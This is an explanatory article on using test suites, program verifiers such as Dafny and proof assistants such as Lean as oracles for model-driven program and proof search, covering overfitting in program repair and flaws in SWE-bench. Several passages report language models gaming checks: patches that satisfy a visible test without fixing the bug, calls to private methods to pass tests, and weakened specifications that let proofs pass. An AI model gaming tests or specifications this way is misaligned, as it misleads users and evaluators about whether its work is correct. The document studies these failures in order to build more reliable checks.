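# Formal verification as an oracle for learned program and proof search

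## What does a verifier decide when a model searches for a program or a proof?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and using software to check the proof. Mathematicians use the same kind of software to check proofs of theorems. In place of a specification, they write a formal statement, which is a mathematical claim in a language that a computer can check. Formal verification gives unusually strong assurance but takes a great deal of labour. *Automating the Formal Verification of Software* (Emily First, 2023) lists Airbus France, Chrome and Android among the users of verified code, but adds that companies still ship nearly all their software without verification.

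Learned models have begun to take over part of that labour. A language model can write many attempts at a program or a proof in the time a person needs for one, but some are wrong, and these can look as fluent as the correct ones. Researchers therefore have the model propose candidates (programs, patches or proofs) and use a separate oracle to accept or reject each one, until it accepts one or the budget runs out. This can work even if the model is often wrong, provided that the oracle judges the candidates reliably.

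### Soundness and completeness

The word "oracle" comes from software testing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work. It compares a practical oracle D with an imaginary one, the ground truth G, which always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is right. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it accepts everything that is right. D violates soundness when it accepts a wrong candidate (a false accept) and completeness when it fails to accept a right one (a false reject). The paper notes that a test oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

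A false accept does much more harm to a search than a false reject. After a false reject the model can often propose another good candidate, but a false accept ends the search with a wrong answer. False accepts also become more likely the longer the search goes on. If an oracle accepts one wrong candidate in a hundred and its errors are independent, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, after 100 wrong candidates, and over 99 per cent after 500. An error rate that is acceptable for a single check can therefore be far too high for a search that makes thousands. The real risk may be higher than this calculation suggests, because a model that trains on the oracle's decisions can learn to produce the wrong candidates that the oracle accepts.

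### Three kinds of oracle

| | Test suite | Automatic program verifier | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | a program | a program, its specification and proof annotations | a formal statement and a proof |
| What it does | runs the program on chosen inputs | derives logical conditions and sends them to a solver | builds a proof term, which a small kernel checks |
| Returns | pass or fail for each test | success, a list of unproved conditions, or a timeout | a finished proof, the goals that remain, or an error |
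| Acceptance covers | the tested inputs | every input that the specification allows | every case of the statement |

Each test in a suite fixes an input and a condition on the result, and the suite accepts a program that passes every test. Barr and colleagues define an oracle that judges one run at a time. It takes a stimulus and the observed response, such as the input 5 and the output 25 from a program that squares numbers, and returns true or false. Even if the oracle judged every run correctly, the suite would be unsound as a judge of the whole program because it covers only a few of the possible runs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a model trained on test results can pass the suite with a program that is wrong on inputs the suite omits. This is called test overfitting, and studies of automatic program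 repair have measured it.

An automatic program verifier proves a claim about all of a program's possible runs instead of executing them. Dafny is a programming language with such a verifier built in; Verus verifies Rust programs, and Nagini verifies Python programs. The programmer gives a method preconditions, which its callers must establish, and postconditions, which the method must then establish. The verifier derives proof obligations from the code and the specification. These are the logical conditions that a person or tool must prove before the program counts as correct. According to *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (2025), Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, which passes the obligations to an SMT solver, typically Z3. An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, where the formula may contain arithmetic as well as plain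 logic.

A set of university lecture notes, *Lecture 25*, works through the translation on a method called Triple. Triple takes an integer q greater than 3 and must return 3q. Its body returns 12 if q is less than 5, and otherwise computes 2q + q. The verifier works backwards from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the body to end in a state that satisfies the postcondition. It then has to establish that the programmer's own precondition implies this one:

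3 < q ⇒ ( (q < 5 ⇒ 12 = 3q) ∧ (q ≥ 5 ⇒ 2q + q = 3q) )

The solver receives the negation of this formula. If no value of q satisfies the negation, the formula holds for every q, and the program meets its specification. Triple meets its specification because 4 is the only integer between 3 and 5. With the weaker precondition 2 < q, the solver would find the counterexample q = 3, because 12 is not 9. The solver may also run out of time before it determines whether the formula holds.

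Timeouts are one source of false rejects. Dafny's formulas may contain quantifiers such as "for every index k", and no algorithm can decide the validity of every such formula, so the solver relies on heuristics that sometimes fail on true statements. For example, clearing the lowest bit of a 32-bit word never makes the number larger. According to Dafny's documentation, Dafny proves this when the comparison stays within bit vectors, but fails when the statement converts the result back to an integer. A program that verifies today can also fail after a small edit or a change of Dafny version, because the solver makes some choices at random and others according to the names and order of definitions. A search that uses such a verifier should therefore treat a rejection as "not proved" rather than "wrong".

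With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the user instead states a theorem and then issues tactics, commands that each perform one step of a proof. First's example is the associativity of addition for natural numbers, n + (m + p) = (n + m) + p. The tactic `intros` fixes arbitrary n, m and p, and `induction n` splits the goal into two cases. In the first, n is 0, and `reflexivity` closes the case because both sides simplify to the same expression. The second concerns the successor of n, and the user may assume the equation for n itself. Trying to apply that assumption immediately produces an error because it does not match the goal yet. The tactic `simpl` moves the successor to the outside of each side, `rewrite` applies the assumption, and a second `reflexivity` closes the case. After every tactic, the assistant displays the remaining goals or an error message. When no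 goals remain, the user closes the proof with `Qed`.

Tactics assemble a proof term, a complete record of the argument in the assistant's core language, but only the kernel decides whether that term is a valid proof. Lean's kernel only checks such terms. At worst, a faulty tactic therefore produces a confusing error message, according to the tactics chapter of the Lean manual. The Rocq manual calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. The design keeps the code that users must trust small, however large the surrounding software grows. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, adds that users can export the proof terms and verify them without trusting the code behind Lean's higher-level features.

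For these purposes, a language model that writes proofs is another unreliable tactic. As First points out, a tool that searches for proofs under this oracle has a precision of 100 per cent, because it returns either a proof that the assistant has accepted or nothing at all. Its recall, the share of theorems for which it finds a proof, may be low. The precision figure assumes that the kernel has no faults, and it is relative to a context. In Lean, acceptance means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms that the file and its imports declare.

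### A worked example: Find

Ma and colleagues illustrate their tasks with a small Dafny method, Find, which returns the first position of x in an array. With a slightly more compact loop than theirs, it looks like this:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length                      // range
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x              // match
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x    // first
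{
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length && a[i] != x
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length                    // still in range
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x  // no x so far
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are the specification. They require that the result lie between 0 and the length of the array, that the element at that position be x if the result is below the length, and that no earlier element be x. Positions count from zero, so a result equal to the length means that x does not occur. Exactly one number satisfies all three clauses for any array and any x. There is no precondition, so the guarantee also covers the empty array.

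The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations. They have no effect when the program runs. The verifier needs them because the number of passes through a loop depends on the input, and Dafny has to cover every possibility. It does so by reasoning about one arbitrary pass. After the loop it relies only on the invariants and on the fact that the loop condition has become false. For Find it must prove the following:

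- The invariants hold when the loop begins. At that point i is 0, which is in range, and there are no earlier elements that could equal x.
- Each pass preserves them. Inside the loop i is below the length and a[i] differs from x, so i + 1 is still at most the length, and the stretch without x has grown by one element.
- Every array access stays within bounds. The loop condition tests i against the length before it reads a[i], and the range invariant keeps i from being negative.
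- The loop terminates. The distance from i to the end of the array shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below zero.
- The postconditions hold on return. The loop stops because i has reached the length or because a[i] equals x, which gives the match clause; the invariants give the other two.

Ma and colleagues sort obligations into these same categories and add one that Find does not need, for the preconditions of any method the code calls.

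The beginners' guide to Dafny builds a method much like Find and at first leaves out the invariants. The code is correct, but the verifier reports an error on a postcondition because no invariant states that the loop has covered every element. Adding only the "no x so far" invariant produces a new error, since the index might lie beyond the end of the array. The method verifies once another invariant bounds the index. The verifier therefore rejects a correct Find if the model writes it without annotations, so the model has to supply the proof along with the code.

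By contrast, a wrong candidate might scan from the back and return the last position of x. A tester might search for 7 in [4, 7, 9] and expect 1, search for 5 in the same array and expect 3, and search for 5 in the empty array and expect 0. The candidate passes all three tests because none of the arrays repeats an element, but when it searches for 7 in [7, 4, 7], it returns 2 instead of 0. A sound verifier cannot prove the "first" clause for this program, whatever honest annotations the model adds.

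### Why one checker serves programs and theorems

Lean can check a theorem of pure mathematics and a property of Find with the same kernel because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, or "propositions as types". Programming languages use types to record what an expression produces, such as a number, a list, or a function from lists to numbers. In the core languages of Lean and Rocq, a type can also express a proposition, and the terms of that type are its proofs. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n), and a proof by induction is a recursive function. The associativity theorem is therefore a type, and the tactics in First's example build a function of that type. To check the proof, the kernel verifies that the term has the theorem's type, much as a compiler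 verifies that a function returns a number. To verify Find in the same way, the programmer writes it as a function, states its three clauses for all arrays and all x as a theorem, and looks for a term of that type. Dafny has no such kernel, but its proofs also resemble programs. *Lecture 25* proves that the sum of two joined sequences equals the total of their separate sums with a lemma that calls itself on a shorter sequence, and the recursive call supplies the induction hypothesis.

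The kernel checks a finished proof term by applying fixed rules, and a longer proof mainly takes more time. Finding a proof is hard because every goal admits many tactics with many possible arguments. First describes the space of possible moves as too large for a proof assistant to explore without guidance. A program could in principle list all proofs in order of length and check each one. It would eventually find a proof of any provable statement, but nobody could say in advance how long that would take, and on an unprovable statement it would run forever.

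Large formal proofs have taken people years to write. According to First, the proof of a verified C compiler took three person-years and is more than three times as long as the compiler's code, while the proof of an operating-system microkernel took 11 person-years. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. The newspaper also reported Anthropic's statement that its Claude model had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so people need to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions behind it and any axioms.

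Automatic program verifiers have to find a proof as well as check the candidate. Their rejections can be erratic because the solver searches for a proof afresh each time. Annotations move some of this work from the solver to whoever writes the candidate. The kernel of a proof assistant only checks proofs, so people, tactics or models must do the whole search.

How far a search can rely on these verdicts depends on three things. The first is whether the verifier rejects every wrong candidate, however many the model tries. A kernel is small but it is still software, and Dafny's verdict depends on its translator, on Boogie and on Z3. The second is whether search and training can use the verdict. Ma and colleagues observe that when an untrained model must write a program together with its proof, nearly every attempt fails and receives the same reward, so a proof one step short of completion scores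 no better than code that does not compile. The third is whether the specification captures what its author meant. The method in the Dafny guide returns a negative number when the element is absent, whereas Find returns the length of the array. Each program violates the other's specification, and no verifier can determine which convention the caller intended.

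## How badly does program repair overfit its tests?

Automatic program repair is the search for an edit that removes a bug, usually with a test suite as the oracle. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a suite in which at least one test fails, then works through four steps:

1. It locates the fault by recording which statements each test executes. Statements that run mostly in failing tests are the main suspects.
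2. It proposes edits. GenProg, an influential tool for C programs, deletes, inserts or replaces whole statements. It takes the new ones from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that the code needed for the repair already exists there.
3. It runs the tests on each edited program. GenProg's search is genetic: it scores candidates by how many tests they fail, then mutates and combines the better ones.
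4. It keeps a candidate that passes every test.

*PropR* (Gissurarson, Applis and colleagues, 2022) describes GenProg as a tool whose only information about what the program should do comes from the tests. A candidate that passes them is called a plausible patch, but it may behave correctly only on the tested inputs. The tool has no way to prefer correct patches over wrong ones, and the wrong ones are often more numerous. *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* (Zemín, Godio and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Long and Rinard in which the search spaces of many tools contained far fewer correct patches than plausible ones, and sometimes no correct patch.

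The Find method shows how this happens, with the same three tests as before: a search for 7 in [4, 7, 9], for 5 in the same array, and for 5 in the empty array. Here is a faulty body with a patch added at the end:

```
i := 0;
while i < a.Length - 1 && a[i] != x    // the fault is "- 1"
{
  i := i + 1;
}
if i == a.Length - 1 { i := i + 1; }   // the patch
```

Without the last line, the method never moves past the final element. It returns 2 instead of 3 when it searches for 5 in [4, 7, 9], but passes the other two tests. The right repair is to delete "- 1". The patch instead copies an existing statement to the end and adds a condition to it, which makes all three tests pass. But the patched method returns 3, meaning "absent", when it searches for 9 in [4, 7, 9], where the unpatched method correctly returned 2.

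### How much random testing can miss

More tests would reduce overfitting, but random tests do so slowly when faults are rare. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, and a tester draws k inputs independently from the same distribution. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − e, so the program passes all of them with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues (2026) work out the case of e = 0.0001 and k = 1,000, where the wrong program passes with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905.

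The patched Find can easily have an error rate that low. If the tester draws x and the elements of a ten-element array at random from 10,000 values, the method fails only when x equals the last element and none of the other nine, which happens about once in 10,000 tests. A thousand such tests would miss the fault nine times out of ten, and it would take about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

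A tester who chooses the inputs can do much better, since a single search for the last element exposes the fault. Programmers often make mistakes at boundaries, so a suite that concentrates on boundaries has a higher effective e for those mistakes. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this and say their formula does not describe how people build benchmarks, but they argue that chosen tests help only with faults that someone foresaw. The binary search in Java's standard library computed a midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2, which overflows when the array is large enough. The error went unnoticed for nearly a decade because nobody tested it with such an array. A proof avoids the sampling problem by covering every input that the specification allows.

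### The first measurements

Early reports of repair tools counted plausible patches. Much of this work used IntroClass, a set of faulty programs that students wrote for six small assignments, such as finding the median of three integers. Zemín and colleagues report that a study by Ke and colleagues listed GenProg patches for 287 of 778 IntroClass faults and found that they passed 68.7 per cent of an independent set of tests. A program that fails even one valid test is wrong, so every patch could be wrong despite this pass rate.

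In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-examined GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They also built Kali, which patches programs by deleting functionality. Deletion can satisfy a weak test suite. If a test fails because a statement crashes, removing the statement may make the test pass, and no other test will fail unless it exercises what the statement was for. Qi and colleagues concluded, in a passage that Zemín and colleagues quote, that the three tools were "overwhelmingly less capable of generating meaningful patches than we initially understood". Gissurarson and colleagues cite a later check by Martinez and colleagues, in which only one of 20 patches that passed the tests was a real repair.

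Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, described the problem as overfitting and measured it with held-out tests: the tool searches with one suite, and the researchers judge its patches with another. IntroClass suits this design because each assignment has two suites, one written by the course instructor and one generated by a tool called KLEE to exercise every branch of a reference solution. Zemín and colleagues report that adding the second suite eliminated between 40 and 50 per cent of the patches that had passed the first. According to *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025), Smith and colleagues found that repair lowered performance on the held-out tests. The patched Find is a small example of how that can happen.

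Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, tested whether tools that analyse what a program computes overfit less than GenProg, which does no such analysis. They mainly studied Angelix, which replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown, executes the program symbolically on the tests, and solves for the values that the unknown must take for the tests to pass. It then builds an expression that produces those values. This reasoning is exact, but the constraints come only from the tests, so Angelix can still overfit. In an example from the paper, the expression must give 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both y − x and x satisfy this, but when x is 1 and y is 5, they give 4 and 1 respectively. Angelix prefers the expression closest to the original code, which is a sensible guess but may be wrong.

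Le and colleagues ran Angelix on 225 IntroClass programs with the instructor's tests. It patched 81, and 61 of those patches (75 per cent) failed at least one held-out test. On Codeflaws, a collection of faulty entries to programming contests, it produced 81 patches, of which 44 (54 per cent) failed. Two other synthesis methods and an older tool, SemFix, had higher failure rates on both collections. Giving Angelix more of the instructor's tests changed little. With a quarter of the suite, 72 of 86 patches overfitted (84 per cent), and with three quarters, 52 of 66 did (79 per cent). However, Zemín and colleagues count only 13 to 18 tests per assignment, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen with a hundred.

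### Patches judged against a specification

Held-out tests can also accept incorrect patches, so Le and colleagues' overfitting rates are lower bounds. Zemín and colleagues replaced the held-out tests with formal specifications, writing preconditions and postconditions for the six IntroClass assignments. They translated the patched programs into C# and ran Pex, a tool that uses symbolic execution and a constraint solver to search for an input that violates the postcondition. When Pex found one, they ran the patched program in its original language on that input to confirm the failure.

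Pex finds bugs and does not prove their absence. The researchers counted a patch as correct if Pex could not break it, so any error in their totals favours the repair tools. They also repeated the experiment after adding about 100 and about 1,000 tests to each suite. Adding up their results by tool gives the following numbers of correct patches out of all plausible ones:

| Tool | Benchmark's own tests | About 100 more | About 1,000 more |
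|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 23 of 89 | 33 of 36 | 16 of 20 |
| Nopol | 6 of 32 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| GenProg | 30 of 127 | 10 of 256 | 11 of 193 |

With the original test suites, about three quarters of the plausible patches from Angelix and GenProg were wrong, as was an even larger share of those from Nopol, which repairs faulty conditions in Java programs. A fourth tool, AutoFix, produced one patch, which was also wrong. The programs being repaired are rarely longer than 30 lines.

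The larger suites greatly changed the results for Angelix and Nopol. With 100 more tests, Angelix produced fewer than half as many patches but more correct ones, and nearly all its patches were correct. The three wrong patches were all for an assignment that reverses the digits of an integer, where the added tests covered only the numbers from −64 to 63. Larger suites also slow the search. Under a two-hour limit, Angelix timed out on 5 programs with the original tests, 47 with the first extension and 69 with the second, which probably explains why its number of correct patches fell to 16.

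The GenProg results are harder to interpret. The larger suite contains the smaller one, so the extra tests cannot have made more patches acceptable. Zemín and colleagues attribute the doubling to the randomness of GenProg's search. But they ran the tool ten times on each program, so chance seems a weak explanation for such a large change. The row shows at least that a larger suite does not guarantee better patches from every search.

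They also used Pex to check how reliable held-out tests are. From the published data of Le and colleagues they collected 2,120 distinct Angelix patches, 422 of which passed the benchmark's held-out suite. Pex found a failing input for 342 of those 422, or 81 per cent. Many of the patches are variants for the same student program, which may distort that share, but counting by program gives a similar result: 61 programs had at least one patch that passed the held-out suite, and only 16 of those had one for which Pex found no failing input. It is unclear how the published files correspond to the original experiments, so these figures can't be used to correct Le and colleagues' totals, but they do show that passing a second small suite is weak evidence of correctness.

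Nilizadeh and colleagues (2021) did a similar audit on different programs. They used OpenJML, which tries to prove that Java code meets its specification, whereas Pex only searches for failures. Such audits need a specification for every program, which is far easier to write for the median of three integers than for a change to a web framework.

### Language models on real repositories

Language models now propose most of the patches that researchers study, and the usual benchmark is SWE-bench. Its tasks come from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the project's code, and its patch must pass hidden tests that developers wrote with the original fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged to be sound.

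Because those tests are hidden, many tools have a model write a test from the issue and use it as the oracle during the search. Ahmed and Shinnar measured the overfitting on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of them (22 per cent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33 per cent). Both models are several generations old, so current rates may differ.

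When a patch did not pass, the model could then revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, this led to 22 more passing patches, but about two thirds of those failed the hidden tests. In one task, about inconsistent quotation marks, the model chained three text replacements that made the visible test pass but solved nothing else. Other patches accessed private methods to satisfy a test. Even when the test was hidden from the model, 13 of the 18 patches that passed overfitted. Revision still produced a net gain of four solved tasks on this benchmark.

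The hidden tests used as ground truth in that experiment also accept wrong patches. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on both the developers' patches and the patches that coding agents had submitted. Two of the researchers examined the cases where the results differed. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the Seaborn library handle missing data. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. It passed the original test, which removes values from x and y together, but failed when only x had a missing value.

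Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. Of these, 23 are in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks, and 26 are in SWE-bench Verified, with some in both. In Lite, 170 of the 599 patches accepted for these tasks (28%) were wrong; in Verified, 92 of 584 (16%) were. These rates apply only to tasks already known to have weak tests. The researchers also found that the program for reading test logs misread results longer than one line, and correcting it exposed more wrongly accepted patches. Together, the two problems accounted for 345 wrong patches on the two leaderboards.

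The 345 false accepts are a modest number when spread over nearly 90 leaderboard entries. The leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0 to 53.6 per cent, and no agent on SWE-bench Lite lost more than 2.7 points. Amrollahi and colleagues cite an inflation of 6 to 7 points from this work, but the work's own leaderboards do not support that figure. The true number of false accepts is probably higher than 345, because the method can examine only tasks that some agent has apparently solved and detects only the errors that GPT-4o's extra tests reveal.

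### Tests that reject correct patches

Test suites can also reject correct programs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They judged that 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description, in most cases because a correct solution could fail.

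The most common flaw, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that requires one particular implementation. For one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One task in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, describes a single issue with a function for modular roots, but its tests cover three issues that the developers had fixed together.

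OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That is 82 tasks, or about one in six of the 500 even if all the others are sound. Some models pass such tests because they were trained on the project's code or release notes. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning mentioned the version in which the project had introduced it.

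These errors make the figure of 22 per cent from Ahmed and Shinnar less certain, because some of the 50 patches that failed the hidden tests may have been correct and some of the 179 that passed may have been wrong.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a similar audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken, with some tests rejecting correct solutions and others accepting incomplete ones. AI agents under human supervision judged that tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution were the main problem in 4.1 per cent of tasks, while a separate panel of engineers put the figure at 9.4 per cent. The gap between those estimates shows how hard it is to judge a test suite, even for people who have the reference solution.

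### How far stronger tests can go

The obvious remedy is to write better tests. Amrollahi and colleagues, who argue for proofs, agree that stronger tests close many practical gaps and that people should keep writing them. The best evidence comes from Angelix, where about 100 added tests raised the share of correct patches from 26 to 92 per cent. Most of those tests were bounded-exhaustive: they covered every input within a small range, such as all triples of integers from −2 to 2 for the median assignment. The same approach would catch the bad patch to Find at once, because the fault appears in an array with one element.

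Gissurarson and colleagues used properties as tests in PropR, a repair tool for Haskell programs. A property is a condition that should hold for every input, such as sin(x) = sin(x + 2π). QuickCheck evaluates each property on random inputs, 100 by default. Using properties reduced the share of overfitted patches from 85 to 63 per cent, but most of the accepted patches were still wrong.

Additional tests also need correct expected results. Zemín and colleagues obtained them from correct reference programs, and Yu and colleagues compared each submission with the developers' own patch, but someone with a bug to repair has neither. Gissurarson and colleagues warn that if the expected results are generated from the current program, the new tests may record the faulty behaviour as correct.

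Testing against properties requires no reference program, but somebody must write enough properties. For Find, the three clauses of its specification would be enough, and QuickCheck could check them on any array it generated. Whether it found a given fault would depend on which arrays it tried. Trying every small array would expose the bad patch, but an overflow like the one in Java's binary search would go undetected until a test used an array large enough to trigger it.

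## Does a proof checker remove this overfitting?

Unlike a test suite, a proof checker does not judge a program on a sample of inputs. The case for using one as the oracle rests on two premises:

1. The checker is sound. Whenever it accepts a proof that a program meets a specification, the program does so on every input that the precondition allows.
2. The specification stays the same throughout the search, so no candidate can pass by changing it.

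If both hold, an accepted program will not fail on any held-out input, however large the search was, provided that the test checks only what the specification requires. The bad patch to Find passed three tests but failed whenever x occurred only at the end of the array. If Dafny is sound, a version of Find that it has verified will not fail on any such array.

Program repair tools often overfit to their tests, First also writes, whereas a proof assistant "infallibly judges a proof's correctness", although a proof may be harder to produce than a patch. "Infallibly" is right only if the checker is sound, and even then users have to be careful. Isabelle, another proof assistant, has the keywords `sorry` and `oops`, which skip a proof but still pass the checker, so First and her collaborators had to extend their checker to discard any proof containing either.

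Amrollahi and colleagues see two ways for a model to game a proof checker. It could exploit a fault in the kernel, which they consider rare, or satisfy a specification that does not express what people wanted. They regard only the faulty specification as a practical danger.

*Execution-free program repair* (Huang, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Proof2Fix, a repair tool for the Eiffel language that can edit the specification as well as the code. It looks for changes to the code, preconditions or postconditions that make a failed proof succeed, and its verifier, like Dafny, uses Boogie and Z3. Any routine verifies if its precondition is `False`, because no input satisfies it. To catch such edits, the tool inserts a false assertion at the start of the routine and discards the edit if the routine still verifies. Out of 80 failed proofs, it found an edit that verified for 66, but after checking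 the edits by hand, the researchers considered only 30 of the failures properly fixed. Many of the other edits had restricted the precondition too much or weakened the postcondition.

### What false accepts do to a search

Suppose that a share p of a model's candidates is correct, and that the oracle accepts all of these along with a share q of the wrong ones. Correct candidates that pass then make up p of the total, and wrong ones that pass make up (1 − p)q. The probability that an accepted candidate is correct is

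p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.05, the probability that an accepted candidate is correct is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 0.17. The oracle rejects 95 per cent of the wrong candidates, yet about five out of six that it accepts are wrong. To raise the probability to 0.99, q would have to fall to about one in 10,000. A longer search is more likely to return something, but what it returns is no more likely to be correct, because the number of candidates does not appear in the formula. With q = 0, the probability is 1, however small p is.

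*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the oracle and a much larger suite as the ground truth. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

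Stroebl and colleagues also found that acceptances became less reliable as the search went on. A model's later attempts at a task are no worse than its first, but the easy tasks are over after a few attempts, so late acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where p is small. With q = 0.05, an accepted program is correct 95 per cent of the time if p is 0.5, but only 2 per cent of the time if p is 0.001. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best policy for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted was to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if computation was free. With smaller penalties, the best stopping point came much later for some models. An oracle with no false accepts removes this reason to stop, and they give proof checkers as their example.

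False rejects have a different effect. If the oracle also rejects a share r of the correct candidates, p(1 − r) replaces p wherever it stands for correct candidates that pass:

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q)

If the oracle never accepts a wrong candidate (q = 0), every accepted candidate is correct, and false rejections only make the search take longer. When 1 per cent of candidates are correct (p = 0.01) and the oracle rejects 90 per cent of those (r = 0.9), the search needs 1,000 candidates on average instead of 100. If the oracle also accepted 5 per cent of wrong candidates (q = 0.05), the same false rejections would reduce the probability that an accepted candidate is correct from 17 to 2 per cent. A search can therefore tolerate a very strict oracle as long as the oracle never accepts a wrong candidate. The calculation assumes that the rejections are independent, so that some correct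 candidate eventually passes. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle might reject every correct solution to a task, but they are unsure whether this happens in practice.

### Combining provers without a vote

When several models give different answers and nobody can check them, people usually take a vote or weight the answers. This fails when only a few are correct. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that for many problems the model produced correct answers, but only rarely. A majority vote discards such answers, but a proof checker would identify them if they came with formal proofs.

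*Diversity-Driven Automated Formal Verification* (First and Brun, 2022) presents Diva, a tool built on this idea. Each of Diva's 62 models is trained to predict the next tactic of a Rocq proof and guides its own search for up to ten minutes per theorem. The models differ in size, learning rate, the order of their training data and how much of the earlier proof they take into account. Their inputs also vary between the remaining goals, the tactics so far, the partial proof term and combinations of these. Diva succeeds if any one of the searches finds a proof that Rocq accepts.

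First and Brun tested Diva on 10,782 theorems from 26 software projects:

| Tool | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 1,322 | 12.3% |
| TacTok | 1,388 | 12.9% |
| Diva | 2,338 | 21.7% |
| CoqHammer | 2,865 | 26.6% |
| Diva and CoqHammer | 3,646 | 33.8% |

ASTactic uses one model and TacTok combines two, and both use the same search method as Diva. CoqHammer instead tries to derive the theorem from a set of known facts, and it cannot handle proofs that need induction. Diva proved 781 theorems that CoqHammer did not, and 364 that none of the three earlier tools could prove.

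Most of the gain came from giving the models different information. Eleven models that differed only in the information they received proved 2,053 theorems together, against an average of 785 each. The weakest proved only 257, but adding it could not lower the total. Ten models that differed only in the order of their training data together proved 15 per cent more than their individual average.

The comparison with these two tools does not hold running time equal. Diva can run for more than ten hours on a theorem that none of its models can prove, while ASTactic stops after ten minutes. A model usually finds a proof quickly or not at all, so First and Brun let the models take turns of one second each. On the theorems that Diva proves, this reduced the average time to a proof from 685.5 seconds to 17.2.

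Newer provers succeed far more often, but combining them still helps. According to First, Baldur, which writes whole Isabelle proofs with a language model, proved 47.5 per cent of a test set. An earlier tool, Thor, proved 57 per cent, and the two together proved 65.7 per cent. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) use two commercial provers, Aristotle and Aleph, to verify cryptographic code. They do not have to trust either prover, because Lean's kernel checks every proof.

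### Why a rejection proves little

A proof assistant is close to exact both when it accepts a finished proof and when it rejects one. A rejected proof is invalid as written, unless the checker ran out of time; First's checker allowed ten seconds for each step. But a rejected proof does not show whether the program is correct or the theorem is true, which is the information a search needs.

No checker can close this gap completely. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is never returning a negative number. A computer can eventually discover that a program lacks this property by running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer. Suppose that every program with the property had a proof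 of it in Lean. A second computer could then list all possible proofs until it found one for the program. One of the two computers would always finish, so together they would decide the property for every program, which Rice showed to be impossible. Some correct programs therefore have no proof in Lean, or in any other sound system whose proofs a computer can check.

Proof checking is still useful because the checker only has to examine an argument that someone supplies about one program. Amrollahi and colleagues describe this advantage as "sound acceptance, not complete decision". For instance, a short argument proves that Find terminates, although no algorithm can decide termination for every program.

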